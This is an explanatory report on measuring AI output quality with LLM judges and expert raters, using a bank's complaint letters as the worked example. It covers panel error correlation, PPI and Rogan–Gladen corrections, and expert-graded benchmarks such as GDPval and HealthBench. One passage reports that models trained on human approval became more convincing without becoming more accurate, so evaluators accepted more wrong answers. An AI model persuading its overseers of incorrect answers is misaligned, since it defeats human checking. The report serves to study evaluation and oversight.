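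Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because when two judges disagree about a letter, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 26% of letters, their error rates add up to at least 26%, so they can't both be more than 87% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses similar logic to find every set of accuracies consistent with the judges' votes. These include cases where the judges' errors are correlated, so the bank can use the method to detect that a judge is bad, but not to certify that one is good.

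### How many errors language models share

Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did accurate models from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

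To measure how much this weakens a panel, researchers calculate its effective size:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones.

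Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. If their errors had been independent, judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% as a panel. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People disagree on many of the items, but adjusting for this explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and 94%. Weighting the judges by accuracy or using Dawid and Skene's method closed at most 11% of the gap.

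Better judges don't seem to solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was 91 to 93% accurate on a standard test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they shared mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three together provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge, and using the suppliers' more expensive versions did not remove them.

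Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by combining leading models with small, openly available ones. Their panel of 11 models provided as much evidence as 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%). A bank that assembles a panel for variety may end up adding weaker judges.

Panels can still help if the bank has some human verdicts to set the panel's threshold or weights. In the study of student programs, a majority vote of 14 judges caught only 19% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues instead rejected any comment that at least four judges marked as invalid, which caught 31% and still passed 95.5% of the valid ones. They needed the experts' verdicts to choose that threshold. In Rwanda, a panel that gave all five judges equal weight matched the clinicians on only one of the 11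 criteria, while a panel with weights fitted to the clinicians' scores matched them on five.

Treating the judges' votes as separate observations also makes the margin of error too small. When Hossain and colleagues did this with ten small language models judging sets of 100 pairs of answers, up to 28% of the comparisons looked statistically significant only because the votes were counted separately. The bank should count each letter once, however many judges grade it. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted verdicts to find the mistakes they share. For the bank's letters, those verdicts would have to come from its officers.

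## Combining a few human ratings with many machine scores

An AI judge can grade every letter, but with an unknown bias, and officers can grade only a few. To combine the two, the bank can have officers grade a random sample of the letters the judge has graded, measure the judge's average error on that sample, and subtract it from the judge's result for the whole month. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), in *Science* in 2023.

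### Subtracting the judge's average error

Suppose officers would accept 70% of the month's 10,000 replies, though the bank doesn't know this. The bank uses the lenient judge from the previous section, which passes 96% of good replies and fails only 25% of bad ones.

1. The judge grades all 10,000 letters.
2. The bank draws 200 of them at random, and officers grade those without seeing the judge's verdicts.
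3. The bank compares the two sets of verdicts on the 200 letters:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Officers accept | 134 | 6 |
| Officers reject | 45 | 15 |

4. The judge passed 179 letters (89.5%) and the officers accepted 140 (70%), so the judge's average error is 19.5 points.
5. The judge passed 89.7% of the other 9,800 letters. The bank subtracts 19.5 points and gets 70.2%.

As a formula, the estimate is

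(1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ)

where s̃ is the judge's verdict and s the officers', each counted as 1 or 0. The first sum covers the N = 9,800 letters that only the judge graded, and the second covers the n = 200 that both graded.

This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the 200 letters are a random sample, so the judge's expected error is the same on them as on the rest. But the method assumes that the officers are right. If they pass too many bad letters, the corrected estimate will be too high.

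The variance of the estimate is

Var(s̃)/N + Var(s̃ − s)/n

With thousands of machine scores, the first term is tiny. The second depends on how much the judge's error varies from letter to letter. The lenient judge wrongly passes 22.5% of all letters and wrongly fails 2.8%, so its error has a variance of 0.214, slightly more than the 0.21 variance of the officers' own verdicts. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.3 points, compared with 3.2 for the officers' 200 verdicts alone, so the bank would get a slightly more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

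### The tuned version

A tuned version, called PPI++, avoids this problem. It starts from the officers' average and uses the judge only to check whether the 200 letters were easier or harder than the rest:

officers' rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other letters − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best λ is Cov(s, s̃) / ((1 + n/N) Var(s̃)), where Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two verdicts vary together.

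A better judge might pass 95% of good letters and fail 90% of bad ones, which makes its best λ about 0.83. If officers accept 73% of the sample, and the judge passes 72.5% of the sample but only 69.5% of the other letters, the sample probably has a slightly larger share of good letters than the rest. The estimate is therefore 73 + 0.83 × (69.5 − 72.5), or 70.5%.

When there are many more machine scores than ratings, tuning multiplies the value of each human rating by

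1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the officers'. For the bank's 200 ratings, this gives:

| | Officers alone | With the lenient judge | With the good judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ² | – | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| What 200 ratings are worth | 200 | 222 | about 700 |
| Standard error | 3.2 points | 3.1 points | 1.7 points |

These figures treat the machine-scored sample as very large. With the actual 9,800 letters, the good judge makes the 200 ratings worth about 670.

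In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.2, and considers it worthwhile from about 0.4, where each human rating counts for as much as 1.7 ratings would without the judge. The lenient judge fails that test. Arawjo's software also does not calculate anything from fewer than 15 human ratings. With so few, the bank can't estimate λ reliably, and a badly chosen λ can reduce precision by more than the judge increases it.

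The machine scores also reduce only the error from which letters the bank happened to sample, not the error from differences between officers. If 12 officers share the 200 letters, and their acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 6 points as before, the standard error with the good judge is about 2.4 points, compared with 1.7 if differences between officers are ignored.

Arawjo found that skipping the correction because a judge agrees well with people, as some researchers do, can make false findings more likely. With numeric scores and many common measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error. In one demonstration, Arawjo combined several real judges, checked them on separate data and had two people rate a random subset.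 The agreement counted as "substantial", yet the uncorrected scores showed a highly significant difference that did not exist.

### Correcting with the judge's error rates

An older correction works from the judge's error rates instead of its average error. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The formula is

(reported rate + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

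where p is the share of good letters the judge passes and q the share of bad letters it fails. It simply solves the equation for the judge's pass rate. For the lenient judge it gives (0.897 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.147/0.21, or 70%.

The small denominator makes this estimate sensitive to measurement error. If the bank measures q as 0.20 instead of 0.25, the estimate falls to 0.097/0.16, or about 61%. If it measures q as 0.30, the estimate rises to 76%. Errors of this size are normal because a sample of 200 letters contains only about 60 bad ones, and q measured on 60 letters has a standard error of 5.6 points. With the lenient judge, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a standard error of about 9.7 points, three times that of an estimate from the officers' verdicts alone. With the good judge, its standard error is 2.0 points, close to that of tuned PPI.

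*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction and works out when it is better than using the human ratings alone. If the acceptance rate is 70% and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad letters, the judge must be right at least 87% of the time.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even untuned PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, tuned PPI has the lowest variance any standard method can reach. In their simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from tuned PPI.

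They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rivals, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated 10% of the votes as known and estimated how often people preferred Claude. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI, 35 to 44 with ordinary PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. In some cases, none of the intervals from the uncorrected scores contained the true rate in 1,000 repetitions. But tuned PPI doesn't seem to have gained anything from the judges here, because the 41 to 49 known votes in each comparison would alone give an interval of about 25 points.

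Knowing p and q is still useful because it shows whether the judge is too lenient or too harsh. For this reason, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, accept a less powerful test than PPI. They want to certify that a failure rate is below a limit. Suppose the bank will use a system only if fewer than 35% of its letters are bad. At exactly 35%, the good judge would fail 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.05 = 34.75% of letters. To keep the chance of approving a system that bad at 5%, the bank approves only if the judge fails fewer than about 31.7% of letters. This lower cut-off allows for errors in measuring p and q on 200 letters. A system with a true failure rate of 30% would then pass about 73% of the time, compared with about 40% if the bank used only the officers' 200 verdicts.

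### When the calibration letters differ from the letters under test

The calibration set is the set of letters that both the officers and the judge grade. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen to PPI because it can stay unbiased when the share of good letters differs between the calibration set and the letters under test, whereas PPI becomes biased.

Suppose the bank calibrates the lenient judge on letters of which 70% are good, then uses it on a batch of which 50% are good. The judge passes 0.50 × 0.96 + 0.50 × 0.75 = 85.5% of the new batch. PPI subtracts the old error of 19.7 points and gets 65.8%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct share, (0.855 + 0.25 − 1)/0.21 = 50%.

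This works only if p and q are the same in both batches. Lee and colleagues held them fixed in the simulation that shows the advantage. They argue that this is realistic because the bank uses the same judge and prompt throughout. But a batch with more bad letters may also contain harder complaints, on which the judge makes more mistakes.

The assumption is riskier still when the bank reuses p and q for a different model. The judge passed 91.6% of the letters from the more persuasive model in the previous section, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives (0.916 + 0.25 − 1)/0.21, or 79%. The correction widens the new model's apparent lead over the old one from 2 points to 9, when the new model is really 10 points worse.

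Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal with real models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but uncorrected scores from two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the same error rates for both models, widened those gaps to 33 and 22 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For one judge, p + q − 1, which is 0 when a judge does no better than guessing, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

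Calibrating each model separately helped but did not fully solve the problem. The Rogan–Gladen intervals became too wide to be useful. Tuned PPI put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points, and three of the four PPI intervals missed the true value. PPI is unbiased in theory, so these errors may be due to an unlucky choice of calibration questions.

Fiedler recommends measuring p + q − 1 separately for each model and being suspicious if the results differ. This check can miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and the judges seemed about equally good at grading both, but Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind. The check also needs human ratings of each model's answers, which uses up much of the saving from sharing error rates.

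Lee and Fiedler disagree mainly about what is likely to stay constant. If the bank draws its 200 letters at random from the batch it wants to assess, it doesn't have to decide who is right, because neither method then needs error rates from other data. Tuned PPI is the better choice in that case. Chen and colleagues leave the problem of differing batches to future work.

### The factor-two limit

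Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can make a human rating worth more than two human ratings, however many machine scores the bank collects. Twenty ratings would then be worth at most 40, so they could not replace the 200 ratings that a good judge makes worth 700.

If the judge's agreement with the officers is at least 50% but no higher than the model's acceptance rate, b, then ρ² is at most 0.5, and 1/(1 − ρ²) is at most 2.

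Dorner and colleagues' proof starts with the Cramér–Rao bound, a mathematical limit on how precise any unbiased estimate can be with given data. The judge's pass rate alone is consistent with many combinations of b, p and q, so the human ratings are needed to distinguish them. The bound equals the variance of tuned PPI, so no unbiased estimate from the same data could be more precise.

They then maximize ρ² over b, p and q under the condition. ρ² is largest when the judge never passes a bad letter and its agreement exactly equals b. In that case, ρ² = (2b − 1)/(2b), and each human rating is worth 2b. The limit of two therefore applies to a nearly perfect model. At an acceptance rate of 70%, a judge that meets the condition can make each rating worth at most 1.4.

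The limit doesn't apply to the good judge on the bank's letters because the judge agrees with the officers on 93.5% of them, and the officers accept only 70%. The same judge becomes less useful as the model improves. If the bank switches to a model with a 95% acceptance rate and the judge's p and q stay the same, the judge agrees with the officers on 94.75% of letters, just below the acceptance rate, and each officer rating is worth only 1.7 ratings instead of 3.5.

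High agreement doesn't guarantee any gain. If officers accept 90% of letters and a judge passes 90% at random, they agree on 82% of letters and the judge's pass rate is unbiased. But ρ is zero, so the judge's scores don't make the estimate from the human ratings any more precise.

For stronger judges, Dorner and colleagues prove a looser limit of 2/ε, where ε is the judge's error rate divided by the model's. The good judge is wrong on 6.5% of letters and the model on 30%, so ε is 0.22 and the limit is about 9, well above the actual multiplier of 3.5.

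In 2024, Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain for leading models on a multiple-choice test and a set of chat comparisons. The gain was below two in almost every case, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model it graded. The exception was a leading model grading the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When they used the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the gain also slightly exceeded two for one model that was 5 points less accurate than the judge.

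Judges have improved since then, and some tasks are easier to judge than to perform. The three judges that Hossain and colleagues tested in 2026 correctly picked the better of two answers 91 to 93% of the time. If each answer is equally likely to be the better one and the judge is equally accurate either way, each human rating combined with the judge's scores would be worth 3 to 4 human ratings used alone. This is consistent with the theorem, because a model that wins half of its comparisons scores only 50%, far below the judge's accuracy.

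The theorem applies when the ratings come from a simple random sample and the correction is unbiased without further assumptions. The bank could work outside these conditions by reusing error rates from an earlier study, but the same practice reversed Fiedler's comparison.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang reached a similar result earlier, in *The Price of Debiasing Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Evaluation* (2018). They used human ratings to correct metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, with a method that Dorner and colleagues describe as essentially the same as PPI. It reduced the number of human ratings needed by only about 10%, close to the reduction with the bank's lenient judge. Chaganty and colleagues also proved that no method could do better in the worst case. Dorner and colleagues' later proof covers every case with yes-or-no scores and links the possible reduction to the judge's accuracy.

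### Amazon's search study

Amazon has used PPI to decide which version of a product search to launch. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) first tested the method on public data. The goal was to estimate the share of the first four search results that were relevant. People had rated the results of 30 searches, and Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, rated those of 60,000 more. Adding the machine ratings cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 percentage points, about what 48 human-rated searches would give without machine ratings.

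The figures are less reliable than they look. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026), the full paper on the same work, gives a standard error of 3.50 in one place, but its table of results by sample size shows 4.45 with 60,000 machine-rated searches, which is no gain. The same table shows 3.45 with 300 and 3.67 with 3,000. In theory, extra machine scores shouldn't make the estimate worse. The paper's charts come from 50 repeated draws of the human-rated searches. If the standard errors do too, each could easily be off by 10%.

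The real decision concerned a shopping service in India, where many customers mix Hindi and English in their searches. Amazon wanted to know whether a language model should rewrite these searches in plain English, and which of two prompts worked better. It had a few days before launch and no dedicated annotators. Experts spent two hours rating results for 100 searches, and the judge rated another 8,400. In the corrected estimates, the simpler prompt ranked first, the other prompt second and the existing search last. The uncorrected scores didn't separate them, because the judge scored all three too highly.

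Amazon then ran an A/B test. The simpler prompt increased daily sales by about 4% and clicks by nearly 6%, and Divekar reports that the test confirmed the ranking. This is encouraging, but a random guess would pick the best of three options a third of the time. The 100 human-rated searches alone had also put the simpler prompt ahead of the existing search, with 65.7% of results relevant against 61.1%. The study shows that two hours of expert time can be enough for a useful decision, but not how much the machine scores contributed.

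### Planning the number of ratings

The bank can work out in advance how many ratings it needs. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts with n*, the number of ratings that would be enough without a judge. If the judge grades N letters in total, the number of human ratings needed is

n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1)/(1 − ρ²))

In Kim's example, a study that would need n* = 200 human ratings without the judge needs only 65 if the judge grades 2,000 items and ρ² is 0.7. Adding more machine scores helps less and less, because the number of human ratings needed can never fall below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

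Suppose the bank wants a margin of error of ±2.5 percentage points at an acceptance rate of about 70%. Without machine scores, officers would have to read 1,291 letters, which takes 43 hours at two minutes each. If the good judge grades all 10,000 letters, officers would have to read about 405, which takes 13.5 hours. With the lenient judge, they would still have to read about 1,180.

The bank has to estimate ρ² before it starts, and an estimate from a small pilot study is unreliable. In a pilot of 50 letters, the good judge would disagree with the officers on about three. By chance it might disagree on only one, and the bank would then plan for about 130 ratings, which is far too few. If it disagreed on six, the bank would plan for about 680. It is safer to assume a lower ρ² than the pilot estimate, and to calculate the final margin of error from the main study.

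The judge may also be better at some kinds of complaint than others, and Kim suggests rating more letters of the kinds where it is weak. In one example with two groups of 500 items, ρ² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. To do as well as 200 ratings without the judge, the most efficient split needs 33 ratings from the first group and 61 from the second. A split that rates mostly items from the first group needs 195 in total, almost as many as with no judge. But the best split rarely needs many fewer ratings than sampling both groups at the same rate. The reduction was at most about 13% in Kim's comparisons, and barely 2% when the judge was only moderately better on one group.

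*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simpler method, which uses the machine scores to organise the human sample, and adding a correction only if it improves the result enough to be worthwhile. For yes-or-no verdicts, the simpler method can capture the whole gain. The good judge passes 69.5% of the bank's letters, so the bank could draw 139 letters at random from those the judge passed and 61 from those it failed. The share of these 200 that officers accept is already an unbiased estimate of the acceptance rate, with a standard error of 1.7 points, the same as tuned PPI. The bank doesn't need to choose λ or estimate the judge's error rates, and if the judge is useless, the result is about as good as an ordinary random sample of 200.

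## What studies with expert raters have found

These corrections rely on the officers' verdicts being correct, and the examples are based on two minutes per verdict. Both assumptions are harder to defend when the output is a financial model or medical advice instead of a letter. In several large studies since 2025, professionals have graded such work or written the criteria that a machine uses to grade it.

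### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested models on the kind of work that companies pay professionals to do. It covered 44 mainly digital occupations, in fields such as law, nursing and real estate. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and an expert's finished work, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

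Other experts from the same occupations graded the results on 220 of these tasks. They saw the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled products. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so each model had 1,980 comparisons with a professional's work. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. The experts could sometimes guess who had made a product, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

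Experts who graded the same product agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. OpenAI built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Picking winners at random would score 50%, so the automated grader achieved only about three quarters of the experts' improvement over guessing. It agreed with the experts less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because it favoured them, and OpenAI still recommends human experts.

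Under the formula for tuned PPI, such a grader could save little expert time. If each side wins about half the comparisons and ties are rare, 65.7% agreement means a correlation of about 0.31, so using the grader would make each expert verdict worth only 1.1 verdicts without it. Having another expert grade everything in the machine's place would raise that figure only to about 1.2, so the main obstacle is that the experts disagree with each other.

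A win rate also doesn't measure how much of the work a company could use. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review a sample of the GPT-5 products that had lost. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the professional's version. In 23% of cases, they thought GPT-5's product was better. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. If every product that won or tied was usable, at most about 18% of its work (29% of that 61%) was unfit for use.

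Scores have risen quickly since then. Human experts also judged GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, according to AiNews' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 to boost professional productivity and agentic work*. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported wins or ties in 84.9% of comparisons for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. At this level, one professional's work is no longer a very demanding standard, and comparing models with each other is more informative.

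The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks models on the Elo scale in *GDPval-AA v2.1*, its own version of the test. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. A ten-point lead means winning about 51% of the time. These scores are almost no guide to whether a client would accept the work.

Other researchers have reused the experts' tasks without asking experts for new verdicts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare each model's product with the expert's, using a rubric and the source files. As a check, the study compared three AI judges, which gave exactly the same verdict on 72 to 77% of comparisons. This agreement doesn't show that professionals would have agreed with the judges, because the judges can share mistakes.

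### HealthBench and its successors

Physicians wrote the grading criteria for HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians helped build the test, which has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. A criterion might give points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, or deduct them for recommending a dangerous dose. GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points.

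To check the grader, OpenAI asked physicians whether answers met 34 more general criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts. Most cases had two physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of them. Because physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, they would often have agreed by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, is just under 0.4.

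Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, but that still means their individual pass rates have a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. This is close to the 6 points assumed earlier for the bank's officers, so a small panel would limit precision here too.

*HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) used 525 tasks from physicians' conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical work. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric. The grader was GPT-5.4, according to OpenMFM's summary of the study (*HealthBench Professional*, 2026). Other physicians with relevant specialist training wrote their own answers, with web access and unlimited time but no AI.

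The physicians scored 43.7 and ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra and 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, again with GPT-5.4 as the grader. OpenAI wrote the test, supplied the grader and makes several of the models, so bias in the grader toward OpenAI's models could inflate their scores. However, OpenAI deliberately selected tasks that were difficult for its models.

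The physicians' disadvantage depended heavily on the task. OpenMFM gives scores of 32.1 for the physicians and 64.1 for ChatGPT for Clinicians on writing and documentation, but on consultations about patients' care the physicians scored 42.7 and ChatGPT 51.0. On the difficult cases from ordinary use, the two were statistically tied. The physicians may have lost some points for omitting details that they thought a colleague wouldn't need.

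The rubric score of 59 measures something different from the share of answers doctors would accept. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors tried the system before launch in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. That leaves about 28 failures. The rubric rewards thoroughness on difficult cases, whereas these doctors applied a minimum standard to ordinary ones. A bank that reported only the average rubric score for a similar system could make it look much worse than its officers thought it was.

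### How well AI graders match physicians

Later studies have compared AI graders with physicians on other medical tests, with mixed results. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians who had not helped write the rubrics checked one model's answers against 1,296 criteria. The AI grader matched their majority verdict slightly better than each physician matched a reference based on the other two.

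*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, found that all nine candidate graders judged more strictly than two physicians did after resolving their differences. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight AI judges on five clinical tasks, and none matched the physicians' level of agreement on all five.

In the table, agreement is the share of matching verdicts, with the allowance for ties in GDPval. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria, so a grader can't do well by marking everything as met.

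| Study | Measure | AI grader with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| HealthBench, from Borgohain and Mariathas | Macro-F1 | 0.709 | 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme |
| *JHealthBench-L*, English answers | Macro-F1 | 0.667 to 0.674 | 0.728 |
| *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, emergency cases | Agreement | 91% (best judge) | 88% |
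| *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* | Macro-F1 | 0.930 | 0.904 |

The grader in the last row could save a lot of expert time. Its kappa with the physicians' majority was 0.86, and if the correlation is about the same, each physician's verdict on a criterion would be worth nearly four without the grader. Each criterion was specific to a case, which probably made it easier to apply than HealthBench's 34 general ones. Physicians still found some criteria difficult, and their kappas fell to between 0.48 and 0.69 on whether an answer had applied its evidence properly. The study warns against concluding that the grader is better than physicians at such judgements.

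A good result on one task doesn't carry over to the next. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment*, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average score of 71% on a set of published hospital cases, where physicians gave 88%. On emergency cases it was more lenient than the physicians, giving 82% to their 74%. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests models that give second opinions, recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, partly because of the results from Rwanda.

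### Clinicians who disagreed about health advice

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric meant to give clinicians a common way to grade health-related AI output. A panel of 23 experts helped refine its ten criteria, which include accuracy, safety and empathy. Fifteen clinicians then graded 250 items on each criterion, choosing "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree", "strongly agree" or "not applicable". The items were images, videos, answers for pharmacists, letters between doctors, and replies to health questions on Reddit. Three or four clinicians graded each item without being told which model had produced it.

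Any two clinicians chose exactly the same answer only 31 to 53% of the time, depending on the kind of item. Much of this disagreement was about degree, for example when one clinician agreed that a reply was safe and another strongly agreed. When Cornelisse and colleagues merged the two positive answers and the two negative ones, agreement rose to between 59 and 80%. The other 20 to 41% of the time, the clinicians disagreed about whether the output was good enough or whether the heading applied at all.

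Under the rubric, clinicians had to imagine an ideal expert answer before grading. Only three of the 15 were "very confident" that they could do this, and eight were "somewhat confident". If they imagined different ideals, their grades would differ even if they read the output equally carefully. A bank could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance what a letter about a disputed inheritance must contain.

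The clinicians could still tell good output from bad. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's Reddit replies positive grades more than 90% of the time under nine of the ten headings. Replies from Reddit users whose accounts identified them as physicians got negative grades at least 45% of the time under nine headings. This is a poor test of doctors, because those users were not paid to write full consultations and Cornelisse and colleagues did not check their credentials.

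### Outputs that take hours to check

GDPval's experts spent an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task. That time costs $86 at median wages for their occupations, and people with their experience probably charge more. At the same rate, the 1,980 comparisons for one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000, though experts presumably work faster once they know a task. For the bank, 400 verdicts on investment memos that took as long to check would take 727 hours and cost $34,400, compared with 13 hours for 400 letters.

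Checking also uses up much of the time that AI saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a professional who tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough would be only 1.12 times as fast as one working unaided. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons, the professional would be slower than working unaided.

In *AI Decision-Making Performance in Maternal–Fetal Medicine*, 22 specialists each reviewed 100 recommendations in about 40 minutes, or about 24 seconds per recommendation. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.23 for ChatGPT-4's recommendations and about zero for Gemini's. Haste may have contributed to the low agreement, but GDPval's experts took far longer and still disagreed often, so more time alone probably wouldn't have produced a consensus.

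### Errors that experts miss

Experts can also agree and be wrong. Wen and colleagues showed this in 2024 using questions with known answers. They trained language models on human approval, a standard technique, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models more convincing without making them more accurate. People accepted incorrect answers more often than before, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems. The models are old and the time limits were tight, but a bank whose officers have two minutes per letter should take the risk seriously.

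The risk may be greater where models know more than the people grading them. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study from Kenya, five models' answers had a better than 90% chance of a high rating on all 11 criteria. Clinicians' answers had only an 11% chance of a high rating on the criterion of whether they left out critical information. The ratings barely differed among the five models. The models may have been equally good, or the raters may have been unable to see the remaining differences.

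Doctors also seem to have lost part of their advantage as editors. The Decoder reports that on HealthBench they could improve the answers of models from September 2024, but by April 2025 the latest models outscored physicians without any help. An expert who can't write a better answer may still notice a missing warning, but adding a second expert with the same training won't reveal an error that no expert would notice.

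The bank can test for this by planting errors. It could take 100 good letters, change the refund amount or the appeal deadline in half of them, and mix all 100 with the officers' normal work. If the officers catch 40 of the 50 errors, they miss about a fifth of errors of that kind. This works only for errors that somebody at the bank can think of. For medical advice, researchers can also use old cases in which later tests confirmed the diagnosis, as long as the model hasn't seen the outcome.

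### Helping experts to judge

Missing information is one of the few causes of disagreement that a study can remove. Borgohain and Mariathas compared HealthBench conversations that other physicians had sorted by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was badly worded, but on only 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The conversations also differed in other ways, so adding the missing facts might not halve disagreement. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

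Physicians write better answers when they have more time. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on online consultations in China, physicians with ample time and reference works outscored both the original online replies and the strongest model on 200 cases. Physicians in HealthBench Professional worked under similar conditions but scored below the best system, so the benefit varies with the test. Neither study measured whether extra time makes physicians better at grading.

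Dividing a judgement into parts seems to help mainly when the parts are specific. OMNI's clinicians graded ten headings separately and still disagreed a good deal, probably because "context aware" leaves almost as much room for opinion as "good". An officer can answer a specific question such as "Does the letter give the correct appeal deadline?" in a few seconds by checking the record. The bank could leave such questions to a program or an AI judge and ask its officers only whether the remedy is fair. The bank should let the AI judge skip questions it can't answer, though *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that AI raters seldom used that option.

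AI can also point out possible faults for the expert to check. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but also reported some that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with the model found about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist.

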